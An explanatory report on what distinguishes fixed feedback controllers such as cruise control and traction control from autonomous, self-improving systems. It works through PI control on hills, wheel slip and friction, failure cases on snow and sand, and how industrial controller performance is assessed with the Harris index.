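# Fixed devices and self-improving agents: what separates cruise control and traction control from an autonomous system

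## What is being compared, and where the distinction comes from

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen. Traction control keeps the driven wheels from spinning on a slippery road. Both repeatedly read sensors, compute a command and send it to the engine or the brakes without the driver's help. Engineers have built such devices for decades and rarely call them autonomous. They keep that word for self-driving cars, robots that learn to walk and software agents that rewrite parts of their own code. But these systems also sense, compute and act in a loop, and the people who study them disagree about where the boundary lies, or whether there is a sharp one.

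A car's cruise control, set to 90 km/h on a motorway, holds that speed uphill and downhill without the driver using the accelerator. Before an engineer had good reason to call it autonomous, it might need to record how well it holds its speed and adjust its own settings accordingly. It might need to learn to tell a wet road from a dry one, although its designer gave it no way of doing so. Or it might need to decide that 90 is too fast. A system can have some of these abilities without the others.

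### The terms, on one car

The controller is the part of the car that computes the throttle command. The engine, the drivetrain and the moving mass of the car make up the controlled system, which control engineers call the plant. The set point is the chosen speed of 90 km/h. Feedback means that the controller uses the measured result of one command to compute the next. The throttle opens, the speed changes, the sensor measures the new speed, and the controller compares it with the set point again.

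A much simplified rule for such a controller could look like this:

throttle opening (%) = 30 + 2 × (90 − measured speed in km/h)

Suppose the road climbs and the speed drops to 87 km/h. The shortfall is 3 km/h, so the rule gives a throttle opening of 36 per cent. The 2 in the formula is a parameter that engineers call a gain. Changing it to 1 or 4 would not change the form of the rule. The policy is the whole mapping from what the system has observed to what it does. Here, the policy is the complete formula with its numbers filled in, which gives a throttle opening for every speed the sensor can measure. From here on, "device" means a system that turns inputs into outputs by a rule it does not change, as this controller does.

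In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what exists. A machine's ontology is the set of quantities, objects and categories it can use to describe its situation. This controller's ontology has three quantities: measured speed, set speed and throttle opening. The stored value of the measured speed is a representation, an internal state that stands for something in the world and guides action. The controller has no representation of a hill, a headwind or a caravan on the tow bar. It detects each of these only as a measured speed below 90. Its designer chose the three quantities and the controller cannot add a fourth, so its ontology is fixed.

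### Improving performance and revising the terms

Comparisons between devices and autonomous systems often conflate whether a system can judge and improve its own performance with whether it can revise the terms in which it represents the world.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a small program that records the car's speed over each journey, works out how far it strayed from the set point, and lowers the gain if the speed has been swinging back and forth. This is performance assessment, which differs from measuring the present error. A reading of 87 is enough to calculate that the car is now 3 km/h too slow, but not to judge whether 2 was a good gain. After a few weeks, the car may hold its speed better than it did when it left the factory, with a gain that nobody at the factory chose.

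The added program has its own quantities, such as the average deviation over a journey, but the manufacturer chose those as well. If the driver hitches up a caravan, the program may arrive at a different gain, but it does not acquire a category "caravan" that it could keep and use the next time. So a system can improve its performance without being able to revise the quantities and categories it uses. Overlooking this causes a good deal of confusion. Someone who hears that the car "learns" may wrongly expect it to cope with conditions its designer never thought of, and someone who notices that the designer chose every quantity in it may wrongly conclude that it does not really improve.

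### Cariani's four arrangements

Cariani (1998), a researcher in auditory physiology writing about robots that adapt their own sensors, separates the two questions in a diagram that divides any organism or robot into sensing, coordination and action. The sensors determine which distinctions the system can make about its surroundings. The effectors, such as motors, valves and other parts that act on the world, determine its basic actions. Coordination links sensing to action, and can be anything from a simple reflex to an elaborate model that draws on past experience.

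To this he adds a separate loop that evaluates performance and makes adjustments. He describes learning as changing a system's structure or functions through experience to improve its performance, and says these changes must be based in some way on an evaluation of what happened before. His four arrangements differ in whether they have this loop and in which parts of the system it can alter.

| Arrangement | What the evaluating loop can change | An example on the car |
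|---|---|---|
| Fixed device | Nothing, since there is no such loop | The formula above, with a gain of 2 for the life of the car |
| Adaptive coordination | The mapping from sensor readings to actions | The added program that lowers the gain when the speed swings |
| Adaptive sensing and effecting | What the sensors distinguish and which basic actions are available | A car that makes itself a detector for the slope of the road, after doing badly on hills |
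| Adaptivity of all hardware | Any part, including the machinery that computes the commands | A car that also rebuilds its own control circuits |

Unlike the slope-detecting car and the car that rebuilds its circuits, which are imaginary, adaptive coordination is ordinary engineering. Cariani notes that classical theories of learning dealt almost entirely with it and assumed that sensors and effectors keep the same functions throughout. The system may tune a continuous quantity, as autofocus does, or switch between separate mappings, as a classifier does in training. He calls this learning within existing categories and contrasts it with learning new categories, which requires a change in what the system senses. A system that can choose the nature of its own inputs gains what he calls a degree of epistemic autonomy from its designer, who no longer has to foresee every distinction the task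 will need.

A complicated fixed device can easily look adaptive. Suppose the controller stores the last minute of speed readings and uses them in its formula. It will now open the throttle by different amounts at the same 87 km/h, and an observer who sees only the present speed will find the throttle hard to predict. Cariani counts this as a kind of autonomy, since the behaviour depends less on the immediate input and more on the system's history. But the car is still a fixed device, because the formula has stayed the same and nothing has evaluated that formula.

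Even a system that can adapt all of its hardware needs criteria for its evaluating loop. A car that could rebuild every part of itself to hold 90 km/h, for example, would still have that speed as its goal. Cariani remarks that once a system can restructure itself, its performance depends more on the goals implicit in its criteria than on its particular history. He describes such a system as determining how, and how well, it achieves its goals, but the four arrangements do not settle where those goals come from.

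### Who owns the representations

The idea that a machine's concepts belong to someone else is older than Cariani's diagram. In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (1989), Clancey asked whether the representations in several recent programs belonged to the robot, its designer or an observer. He used "robot" for any cognitive model that runs as a computer program, including models of people, to remind researchers that they were dealing with designed artefacts.

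He set out four views of where a robot's knowledge sits. In classical planning, programmers store descriptions of the world in the robot's memory, and the program interprets them as instructions. Stanley Rosenschein placed the knowledge in the designer's specification. The designer writes down how states of the machine should relate to states of its environment and compiles this into a circuit, so the finished machine need not store any descriptions. Philip Agre wrote a program that needed no objective map because its terms depended on what it was doing at the moment, such as the ice cube it had just kicked. The artist Harold Cohen built AARON, a drawing program that follows simple two-dimensional constraints such as finding enough space for a figure. Viewers see depth in its pictures, but that depth is their own interpretation.

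Clancey thought these designs were a real advance on classical planning but left the main difficulty unsolved, because each program still relied on its designer's ontology. Cohen had met this difficulty in practice, because any description of the world that he built into AARON would limit the drawings it could make. Clancey suggested that, strictly speaking, such robots react to their sensors but never perceive, because they never form new ontologies.

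The same sorting works on the car. A passenger may remark that the cruise control has noticed the hill, but the hill is the passenger's concept. The shortfall in speed is the designer's concept, since the designer chose to measure speed and compare it with 90. The controller itself has only the current values. Clancey adds that the designer's ontology can change for the designer. An engineer may realize that what the team called the speed of the car is really the speed of its wheels, and that the two can differ on ice. The engineer's understanding has then changed, but the controller runs exactly as before.

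Clancey stated his argument broadly, saying of Rosenschein's method that the program embodies the designer's ontology even after a learning process has transformed its structures. But the programs he examined were designed by hand, and he gave no example of a system that had learned its features from data. There is little doubt that his conclusion holds for cruise control. For learning systems, it works better as a demand for evidence. Anyone who credits a machine with concepts of its own should be able to point to a distinction it makes that its designer did not supply.

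### What the word autonomy has meant

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, ties autonomy to the source of an agent's behaviour. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts, meaning what its sensors deliver. (The book defines an agent broadly, as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Whether a thermostat qualifies is disputed.) A cruise control uses its percepts at every moment, but its designer supplied the whole rule for responding to them, so by this measure it has hardly any autonomy. The car that tunes its own gain has a little more. This report uses "autonomy" in a sense close to theirs, to mean how far a system's behaviour depends on its own experience and evaluation instead of its designer's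 prior choices. This sense bears more directly on performance than on terms, since an agent can learn a great deal even when its designer selected the kinds of percepts it receives.

Others wanted a stricter use of the word. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that roboticists and artificial intelligence researchers used it so loosely that other terms could draw the same distinctions better. He pointed out that in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, autonomy involves making one's own laws and having one's own identity. He argued that robots would need this kind of autonomy, not just self-regulation, to deal with environments like ours, which are stable on the large scale but unpredictable in their details and so keep producing situations the robot has not met before. Cruise control is a clear case of self-regulation under a law that someone else made. The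 car with the added program is less clear. It changes a number in its law, but the manufacturer set the standard it uses to do so, and Smithers would probably not accept that as law-making.

Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, also looked to biology but began from survival. He related intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its own maintenance, and held that behaviour becomes more intelligent when the system can create and use representations, which need not be formal statements that are true or false. Cruise control falls short on both criteria. Holding 90 km/h serves the driver but does nothing in particular to maintain the car, and the controller creates no representations beyond the kinds its designer provided.

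In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed the word's many uses and found little agreement beyond the idea of self-governance, which is what its Greek roots mean (*auto*, self, and *nomos*, law). Some engineers applied the word to any mobile robot, even one under remote control on Mars. Others meant a robot that carries its own power supply and computer, or one that works without continuing human intervention. Froese and colleagues note that this broad use does not exclude a machine whose behaviour somebody has specified completely in advance. By that standard, a cruise control could reasonably be called autonomous. They propose separating behavioural autonomy, which concerns stable and flexible interaction with an environment, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether a system produces and maintains its own identity, as a living cell does. On the strict constitutive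 view, no present-day robot is autonomous, however stable and flexible its behaviour.

The review treats behavioural autonomy as a matter of degree, and Müller (2012) came to a similar conclusion after a European research meeting on the subject. He also considered autonomy relative to someone or something, including the people who made the system and the people who use it. He thought that artificial systems would need more autonomy to deal with the real world, and that this would mean less control over them but better interaction. On this relative view, cruise control is quite independent of the driver's right foot but almost wholly dependent on its designer.

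*Physical AI* (2026), an October monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges that conventional automation already uses feedback, which reliable machines need to correct deviations in position, speed, force or temperature. But it argues that correcting local errors does not by itself mean that a system selects its behaviour at the level of the task. In one of its examples, an industrial arm welds along the same path all day. It may use sophisticated feedback to keep to the path, but it shows little autonomy if people have specified the task, sequence and responses beforehand. Another arm with much the same hardware receives only a desired outcome. It uses sensor data to select a grasp, detects that the grasp has failed and tries a different one. The monograph places such systems on a continuum from fixed automation through feedback control and adaptive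 robotics to goal-directed agency, and warns against treating the stages as strict classes.

This scale measures something that Cariani's diagram leaves out, so the same machine can count as adaptive on one and fixed on the other. In *Physical AI*, a machine can adapt by choosing another path or another skill, without any change to its learned parameters during operation. If the car on the motorway comes to a closed road and finds its own way round, using route-planning software that has not changed since it left the factory, it has selected its behaviour at the level of the task. That puts it well along the monograph's continuum. But it has not evaluated or altered its own rule for choosing routes, so in Cariani's terms it is still a fixed device.

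## How cruise control and traction control work

### Cruise control on a hill

The simplified cruise control in the previous section computed its throttle command only from the present error, which is the set speed minus the measured speed. Most real controllers also add up the error over time and store the total. This total, which the designer never supplied, is the first feature of a simple device that might look like learning.

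A model of the car shows what that number does. By Newton's second law,

m·dv/dt = F − b·v − m·g·sin θ

where m is the car's mass, v its speed and F the force with which the engine drives it forward. The term b·v is drag, and m·g·sin θ is the part of the car's weight that pulls it back down a slope of angle θ. A tutorial on modelling cruise control, the University of Alberta's *Example*, uses a mass of 1,000 kg and a b of 50 N·s/m. At a set speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), these values give a drag of 1,250 N.

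That resistance is about three times what a real car meets. In *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019), a worked computer model, air resistance grows with the square of the speed. With its coefficients, a 1,000 kg car at 25 m/s meets about 410 N of air and rolling resistance. The simpler formula keeps the arithmetic short, and it hardly changes how much a hill slows the car as long as the controller is adjusting the engine force.

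Suppose the controller uses this rule:

F = F0 + kp·e + ki·∫e dt

The error e is 25 minus the measured speed. The base force F0, 1,250 N, balances the drag on a level road. The proportional term kp·e, with kp = 600, adds 600 N for every metre per second the car is too slow. For the integral term, the controller multiplies each error by the time it lasted, keeps a running total of the results, and multiplies that total by ki = 100. The engine computer then has to convert the force into a throttle opening. In Murray and Åström's model, the same opening produces a different force in each gear and at each engine speed.

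Engineers call this PI control, after its two terms. PID control adds a derivative term, which extrapolates where the error is heading, but cruise control can do without it. In their standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) describe PID control as by far the most common way of using feedback in engineering. They cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97 per cent used PID control.

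Now the road starts to climb 4 metres in every 100. The slope pulls the car back with a force of 1,000 × 9.8 × 0.04 = 392 N. If the engine force stayed at 1,250 N, the car would gradually slow to about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h. It would settle at that speed because the exaggerated drag falls quickly as the car slows, which offsets the slope's pull. With Murray and Åström's coefficients and a constant engine force of 410 N, the car would slow to a stop.

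With the proportional term alone, it slows much less. The car settles at the speed where the extra engine force and the reduction in drag together balance the slope:

600·e + 50·e = 392, so e ≈ 0.6 m/s

The car climbs the whole hill at 24.4 m/s, about 2 km/h too slow. The proportional term cannot remove this remaining error, because with no error the rule would give only 1,250 N, too little for the hill. A higher gain would shrink the error. Åström and Murray plot the response of a standard test system in which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, but the system oscillates more as the gain rises and becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

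With the integral term switched on, the error disappears. The table shows the car's progress from the foot of the hill, assuming the slope begins abruptly and the engine responds immediately.

| Time on the hill | Speed shortfall | Proportional term | Integral term | Total force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s | 0 N | 0 N | 1,250 N |
| 1 s | 0.28 m/s | 170 N | 16 N | 1,436 N |
| 3 s | 0.45 m/s | 268 N | 95 N | 1,613 N |
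| 10 s | 0.17 m/s | 100 N | 318 N | 1,668 N |
| 20 s | 0.02 m/s | 10 N | 385 N | 1,645 N |
| Eventually | 0 m/s | 0 N | 392 N | 1,642 N |

The proportional term supplies most of the extra force at first. The integral term then replaces it, eventually supplying exactly the 392 N needed to climb the hill.

Åström and Murray give a short proof that the error is always zero once the system settles, meaning that the command and the error have both become constant. If that constant error were not zero, its running total would keep changing and so would the command, which contradicts the assumption that the command is constant. The proof holds even if the controlled system is nonlinear or changes over time, so the designer doesn't need to know how steep the hill will be.

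But the system may not settle promptly if the engine is too weak. Both of these works simulate a car on a 6-degree slope (a gradient of about 10 per cent), where the controller commands more than full throttle. The throttle can open no further, so the car stays too slow and the running total keeps growing. When the car regains its set speed, 20 seconds after the hill began, the total is so large that the throttle stays fully open and the car overshoots. It takes another 15 seconds to settle. Engineers call this integral windup. The usual remedy is an extra feedback path that compares the command with what the throttle can deliver and limits the running total accordingly.

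### Whether the stored number is learning

Dividing the 392 N by the gain of 100 gives 3.92. The unit is metres because a speed error added up over time is a distance. The car is 3.92 metres behind where it would have been on a level road. The controller stores nothing else about the hill, and a steady headwind of the same force would have produced the same value.

This is arguably learning. The controller did not have the number at the foot of the hill, but acquired it through experience and held its speed better as a result. Åström and Murray explain that operators of early controllers adjusted a corresponding value, the reset, by hand, and that engineers called one of the first forms of integral control "automatic reset". So the integral term took over a job people used to do. Biologists go further and call feedback with integral action "perfect adaptation".

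The mathematics lends some support too. Replacing the integral term with an F0 that changes at a rate of ki times the error leaves the force the same at every moment. But the system is now described as a proportional controller that adjusts one of its own parameters, which sounds much more like a system that improves itself.

A second hill is a better test of whether the controller improves than the choice of description. When the first hill ends, the integral term is still supplying 392 N that the car no longer needs. The car runs about 0.45 m/s too fast, which brings the running total back to zero. When the car reaches an identical hill a few kilometres on, the controller is therefore in the same state as before the first. The car again loses about 0.45 m/s after three seconds, and would do so on every identical hill that followed.

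So the stored number tracks a disturbance for as long as it lasts. The designer sets the form of the rule and the two gains, and nothing in the car changes them or checks whether other gains would have kept the dip smaller. The controller is still a fixed device because, in Cariani's terms, it uses its history but has no loop that evaluates its performance.

### Traction control

Traction control runs a similar loop on a different quantity. Sensors measure how fast each wheel turns, and the controller multiplies that rate by the tyre's radius to get the speed of the tread. It also needs the car's speed. On a front-wheel-drive car the rear wheels roll freely, so their speed is a good estimate. *Model predictive traction control system based on the Koopman operator* (2026), which presents a controller for front-wheel-drive electric cars, uses this estimate. Estimating the car's speed is harder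 when the motor drives all four wheels, since every wheel may be slipping.

From the two speeds the controller computes the slip:

slip = (wheel speed − vehicle speed) / wheel speed

If the tread of a driven wheel moves at 12 m/s while the car travels at 9 m/s, the slip is (12 − 9) / 12 = 0.25, meaning a quarter of the tread's movement is sliding over the road.

A tyre needs some slip to push the car forward. In *Automotive Engine-Based Traction Control*, Ford engineers Hrovat and Fodor (2019) describe how the forward force rises with slip, peaks and then falls. The sideways force available for steering falls as slip increases. A car with badly spinning wheels therefore accelerates and steers poorly.

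Past the peak, the slip also tends to keep growing. *Vehicle Dynamics Control for Simultaneous Optimization of Tire Emissions and Performance* (2025) explains this with the equation for the wheel's rotation, in which the wheel speeds up whenever the motor's torque exceeds the road's resisting torque. If the motor's torque exceeds the road's maximum resisting torque, the wheel turns faster and the slip grows. Beyond the peak, more slip reduces the road's resistance, so the wheel gains speed faster still, even if the driver keeps the accelerator steady.

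The controller intervenes when a measurement crosses a threshold. *Vehicle traction controller with engine and brake control*, a Ford patent by Hrovat, Simonds and colleagues (1997), describes an engine routine that starts when the average speed of the driven wheels exceeds a set value. The routine delays the spark and reduces airflow into the engine. Hrovat and Fodor add other ways to cut torque, such as shutting off individual cylinders or changing gear, and point out that each has its own delay and limits. Many systems also apply the brakes.

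How much torque to remove depends on the target slip. *Traction Control/ABS*, a page from a control research group in Zagreb, gives 10 per cent as a typical target. With the car at 9 m/s, the target wheel speed is 9 / (1 − 0.10) = 10 m/s, so the wheel in the example is turning 2 m/s too fast. The rest of the task closely resembles cruise control. The controller compares the measured speed with the set speed, and Ford's system uses a PI rule with an added filter to compute the torque from the error. The target wheel speed rises as the car speeds up.

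Unlike cruise control, the 2026 design may reduce but never increase the torque that the driver has requested, because a driver who presses the pedal expects a certain acceleration.

### Where grip peaks

The best slip depends on the road. *A Data-Driven Slip Estimation Approach for Effective Braking Control* (2022) lists coefficients for the friction curves of three surfaces. The Burckhardt formula, a common equation for such curves, gives the friction μ at a slip λ as

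μ = β1·(1 − e^(−β2·λ)) − β3·λ

where μ is the ratio of the tyre's forward or braking force to the load it carries. With the listed coefficients, the formula gives these values:

| Surface | Slip at which friction peaks | Peak friction | Friction at a slip of 0.10 | Friction at a slip of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Wet asphalt | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
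| Snow | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The coefficients come from work on braking, so they apply only roughly to a car that is accelerating. Even so, they help to explain how a fixed target can work on such different roads. A controller that always aimed for a slip of 0.10 would get at least 95 per cent of the available friction on each of these surfaces, without being able to tell them apart. By the same coefficients, the wheel with a slip of 0.25 has so far lost at most about 6 per cent of its forward force. The loss of steering and the risk that the slip will grow uncontrollably are stronger reasons to intervene.

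The sources give different values for the slip at which friction peaks. Another braking study, *Anti-lock Brake System for Integrated Electric Parking Brake Actuator* (2018), puts the useful range for the rear wheels at 0.1 to 0.3 and fits a straight line to tyre tests: best slip = 0.05 × peak friction + 0.13. For the snow in the table, this gives 0.14, more than twice the 0.06 from the other coefficients. Differences between the tyres may explain part of the gap. Karle, Ghugal and colleagues (2014), in *Road Surface Friction Coefficient (Mue) Determination for Traction Control System*, emphasise that the best slip varies with the condition of the tyre as well as the road surface.

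Some systems therefore estimate the friction while the car is moving. Ford's controller uses this estimate to adjust its target slip and its gains. It also lowers the target slip in a bend, to keep more sideways force for steering, and raises it when the driver presses hard on the accelerator with the wheels nearly straight.

Such a controller responds to more conditions than one with a single target, but Hrovat and Fodor do not describe any step in which it checks whether its new gains worked better than the old ones. The engineers worked out beforehand which gains to use for each level of friction, and the controller applies their scheme. Although it can look as if it is learning about the road, nothing in this description would make it handle a patch of snow better in March than in December, even if the car crossed that patch every morning all winter.

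### What the designers fixed

The two controllers differ in what they measure and command, but in both of them engineers settled nearly everything in advance.

| | Cruise control | Traction control |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantities | The car's speed | The speed of each wheel; in Ford's system also the steering angle and the position of the accelerator |
| Target | A speed that the driver selects | A slip, or the wheel speed that corresponds to it, from a stored value or formula |
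| Form of the rule | Base force plus a proportional and an integral term | Often a PI rule as well, which may only reduce the driver's torque |
| Gains | Two stored numbers, 600 and 100 in the example | Stored numbers, or a stored scheme that links them to the estimated friction |
| Switching conditions | A minimum speed, the driver's buttons, and in some cars a cut-out when traction control acts | A threshold for starting, the driver's off switch, and a return to "on" at the next start |

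The set speed is the only item in the table that the driver chooses freely, though within limits set by the designer. The minimum is about 25 km/h in Mazda's *Cruise Control* and about 40 km/h in a Chevrolet manual on ManualsOnline.

Finding the gains takes some judgement, and the University of Alberta tutorial describes the process as tedious trial and error. In its example, the car should reach 10 m/s in under 5 seconds, overshoot by less than 10 per cent and finish within 2 per cent of the set speed. A proportional gain of 100 is too slow and leaves too large an error. A gain of 10,000 gets the car to 10 m/s in less than half a second, which no ordinary car can do. The next trial combines a proportional gain of 600 with a small integral gain, and the final one, with a proportional gain of 800 and an integral gain of 40, meets all the requirements.

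At each attempt, the designer looks at a graph of the result, judges it against the requirements and changes a number. This is performance assessment as defined in the previous section, and the cruise control depends on it completely. But the designer does it at a desk and stops before the car is sold.

### Cruise control on a slippery road

Manufacturers tell drivers not to use cruise control on slippery roads. The Chevrolet manual explains that sudden changes in tyre grip can cause excessive wheel slip and loss of control. *Avoid cruise control on slippery roads*, from the American motoring association AAA, adds that the system can put the car into a skid or a spin on ice and snow.

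The figures above show how this could happen. A 1,000 kg front-wheel-drive car carries roughly half its weight, about 4,900 N, on the driven wheels. On snow with a peak friction coefficient of 0.19, these wheels can push the car forward with at most about 930 N. By Murray and Åström's coefficients, the car needs 410 N to hold 25 m/s on the level, so it has some grip to spare. A 6 per cent hill adds nearly 590 N, bringing the total to about 1,000 N. This is more than the tyres can transmit, so the wheels begin to spin when the controller commands that force.

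How the controller responds to wheelspin depends on which wheels supply the speed signal. If the sensor is on the driven wheels, the measured speed rises as they spin, and the controller cuts the force even though the car is slowing down. If the signal comes from the wheels that roll freely, the measured speed falls, so the error grows, both terms of the rule add force, and the wheels spin faster. Olmsted County's *TZD Tuesday*, a safety notice from a sheriff's office in Minnesota, tells drivers, without citing a test, that cruise control will keep accelerating when the wheels lose traction. That is right for a signal from the free wheels but probably wrong for one from the driven wheels, at least once they are spinning.

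The controller has no variable for grip, so for a given speed and running total it computes the same force on snow as on dry asphalt. A driver who felt the steering go light might ease off the accelerator before the tyres lost grip, but the controller lacks the information to compute that response.

The set speed can also be the problem. AAA points out that a car may hydroplane, or ride up on a film of water, if it meets standing water when the driver has set the cruise control too fast. The controller may have held the set speed perfectly until then. Improving its gains would not help, because the car should have been going more slowly.

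Chevrolet's engineers dealt with part of this by making the cruise control disengage when traction control begins to limit wheel spin. The driver can turn it back on when road conditions allow. The combined system handles a case that the cruise control alone could not, because someone foresaw it and wrote a rule for it.

### Traction control in deep snow and sand

Traction control can fail in the opposite way, by preventing wheel spin that the car needs. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, discussed this problem in a 2006 proposed rule on electronic stability control. Stability control helps keep a car from skidding sideways, and it also cuts engine torque and applies the brakes when wheels slip. The agency listed situations where drivers may want to switch the system off, including rocking a stuck car out of snow or mud, setting off in deep snow, and driving through deep mud or sand. In these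 conditions, the car may need a lot of wheel slip to start or keep moving. A system that reduces the slip can leave the car stuck, or slow it almost to a stop in the middle of a busy junction.

The friction curves above describe firm roads, where a tyre gains nothing by spinning much faster than the car moves. NHTSA's cases involve surfaces that give way under the wheel, where the same measured slip requires a different response. The controller has no measurement that distinguishes the two kinds of surface, so it removes torque at a slip of, say, 0.4 on either one.

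When traction control limits engine power, the accelerator can feel unresponsive. According to Mazda's *Traction Control System (TCS)*, pressing the accelerator in fresh snow will not increase engine power while the system is active, and the driver should turn the system off. Honda's *Turning VSA On or Off* recommends the same for a car stuck in mud or snow, so that the wheels can spin more freely at low speed. A Jeep manual on ManualsOnline describes a "Partial Off" mode for snow chains, deep snow, sand and gravel.

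The off switch lets the driver make a judgment that the controller cannot. When the car is stuck, the driver can conclude that the usual limit on slip is wrong for the surface and suspend it. The controller stores nothing from this. Mazda's system turns back on at the next start, and NHTSA proposed requiring the same of every stability control system with an off switch, so that a driver who forgets to turn it back on does not lose its protection permanently.

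NHTSA's list also includes driving on a compact spare tyre, which can make the slip calculation wrong. The controller multiplies the wheel's rate of turning by a stored radius. A spare with a radius 10 per cent smaller has to turn faster to cover the same distance, so on a driven wheel the formula gives a slip of 0.10 when the tyre is not slipping. The stored radius was correct for the tyres the designer assumed, and a simple controller cannot detect that one of them has changed.

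Careful design can still reduce the problem in snow. Hrovat and Fodor quote a newspaper review of the 2006 Ford Fusion that praised its traction control for allowing some wheel spin on slick roads and then gradually reducing it, which kept the car moving. Ford's engineers achieved this by choosing a better rule, which they built into every Fusion with traction control before it left the factory.

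### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control slows the car when there is a slower vehicle ahead and speeds it up again when the road is clear. Despite the name, the controller need not change itself. The system also measures the distance to the vehicle in front, usually with a radar or a camera, and has a second target, the gap to keep. A simple version computes one force for holding the set speed and another for holding the gap, and uses the smaller of the two.

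Suppose the set speed is 25 m/s and the designer has chosen a gap of two seconds. The car comes up behind a lorry travelling at 22 m/s. Two seconds at that speed is 44 metres, so the controller slows the car to 22 m/s and keeps it 44 metres behind. When the lorry turns off, the force for holding the set speed becomes the smaller one, and the car returns to 25 m/s. The car's speed has adapted to the traffic, but the rule, the gains and the two-second gap have not changed, and they will still be the same after a year of following lorries.

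Measuring the gap to the vehicle ahead introduces new ways to fail. According to a Cadillac manual on ManualsOnline, adaptive cruise control may not detect a vehicle ahead on a winding road, and may not have time to slow the car if another vehicle brakes suddenly or cuts in. When the sensor misses a vehicle on a bend, the controller has no gap to hold and accelerates towards the set speed.

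## How a system can judge its own performance

A cruise control measures its speed error many times a second, but these momentary readings don't let it assess its own performance. A badly tuned controller set to 90 km/h might let the car swing between 85 and 95. Its error is zero twice in every swing, when the car passes through 90. A well-tuned controller on a steep hill may show an error of 2 km/h. Anyone who compared the two at that instant would wrongly conclude that the badly tuned controller was better.

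To judge its own performance, a system needs a record of many errors and a standard to compare them with, because a typical deviation of half a kilometre per hour may be excellent in hilly country but poor on a calm, flat road. The result must also reach someone or something that can act on it. The running total in a cruise control's integral term is only a partial record, because deviations above and below the set speed cancel out, and nothing compares the total with what a better rule would have achieved.

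### The Harris index

Factories have the most developed methods for judging controllers because they have so many controllers. A typical refinery, chemical plant or paper mill has between 500 and 5,000, according to Desborough and Miller in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*. Engineers call each controller, together with the sensor it reads and the valve it moves, a control loop.

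A widely used measure is the Harris index, named after the chemical engineer Thomas Harris. It uses the variance of the controlled quantity, which is the average of its squared deviations:

Harris index = lowest achievable variance / observed variance

Suppose a car's speed on a gusty motorway has a variance of 0.10 (km/h)², and the best possible feedback controller would have reduced it to 0.04. The index is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, on a scale where 1 is best and 0 is worst. The car typically strays from its set speed by about 0.32 km/h, whereas the best controller would have kept this to 0.20 km/h. Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, subtract the ratio from 1, so that 0 is best. Their figure for this car would be 0.6, meaning that a better controller could remove at most 60 per cent of the variance.

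The lowest achievable variance is above zero because every controlled system responds with a delay. Say the controller reads the speed once a second, and a change in the throttle takes two seconds to show up in the readings. A gust that hits the car now disturbs this reading and the next one, whatever the controller does. If the gusts are random, with a variance of 0.032, and half of each disturbance is still present one second later, the unavoidable part is

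0.032 × (1 + 0.5²) = 0.04

From the third reading on, the controller can influence the outcome, and an ideal one would cancel the rest of the disturbance completely. Harris and Seppala give the general formula:

lowest variance = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ_{b−1}²) × σ²

Here b is the delay in sampling steps, σ² is the variance of the random shocks, and each ψ is the fraction of a shock that remains after a given number of steps.

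To compute the index, an engineer needs a stretch of ordinary operating data and the length of the delay. The first b terms of the formula are the same under any feedback controller, so the engineer can calculate the best controller's score from a bad controller's records. The engineer fits a statistical model to the recorded errors and reads off the fractions and the shock variance. This doesn't require disturbing the plant with test signals or building a model of how it responds. Desborough and Miller estimate that such plant models cost 250 to 1,000 dollars each in engineering time and exist for far less than 1 per cent of the processes under this kind of control.

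A high Harris index can mislead. Farenzena and Trierweiler (2007), in *Quantifying the Impact of Control Loop Performance, Time Delay, and White-Noise*, simulated a loop and divided its variance into the parts due to noise, delay and the controller's tuning. When they lengthened the delay from 5 time units to 50, the part due to tuning fell from 52 to 17 per cent. The index would therefore have risen from about 0.5 to about 0.8 without any improvement in the controller, because the longer delay left a smaller share of the variance for any controller to remove.

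A low index does not always mean that something needs fixing. A controller that achieves the minimum variance may have to move its valve violently, and a car controlled this way would be uncomfortable to ride in. Harris and Seppala describe a modified index, by Horch and Isaksson, in which the engineer first specifies how quickly deviations should die away and then measures the loop against that. They also point out that a loop can reach the theoretical minimum and still vary too much for the product it is making, in which case the plant needs changing rather than the controller. Although the calculation is automatic, a person decides what performance is good enough.

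### How well industrial controllers perform

Around the year 2000, Desborough and Miller's company, Honeywell, collected data on 26,000 PID controllers across the process industries. Its software combined the minimum-variance comparison with a measure of oscillation, adjusted for what the loop controlled, such as flow, pressure or level. It rated 16 per cent of the controllers excellent, 16 per cent acceptable, 22 per cent fair and 10 per cent poor. The remaining 36 per cent were "open loop", meaning that for more than 30 per cent of the record an operator had switched them to manual or their output was stuck at a limit.

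The figure probably makes things look somewhat worse than they were. Some of the open-loop controllers were in their normal state, such as those used only at start-up, and Honeywell had an interest in finding problems because it sold monitoring services. Later data from another vendor look better. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, reports on 116 plants that used his company's monitoring software. In those plants, 14 per cent of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, 20 per cent needed tuning and another 25 per cent had only fair tuning. These plants had already paid for monitoring, and the categories differ from Honeywell's, so the two surveys do not show how much the industry improved. Rice (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, draws on nearly 200 plants and writes that loops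 staff assumed were healthy often perform far below their potential, but he gives no percentages.

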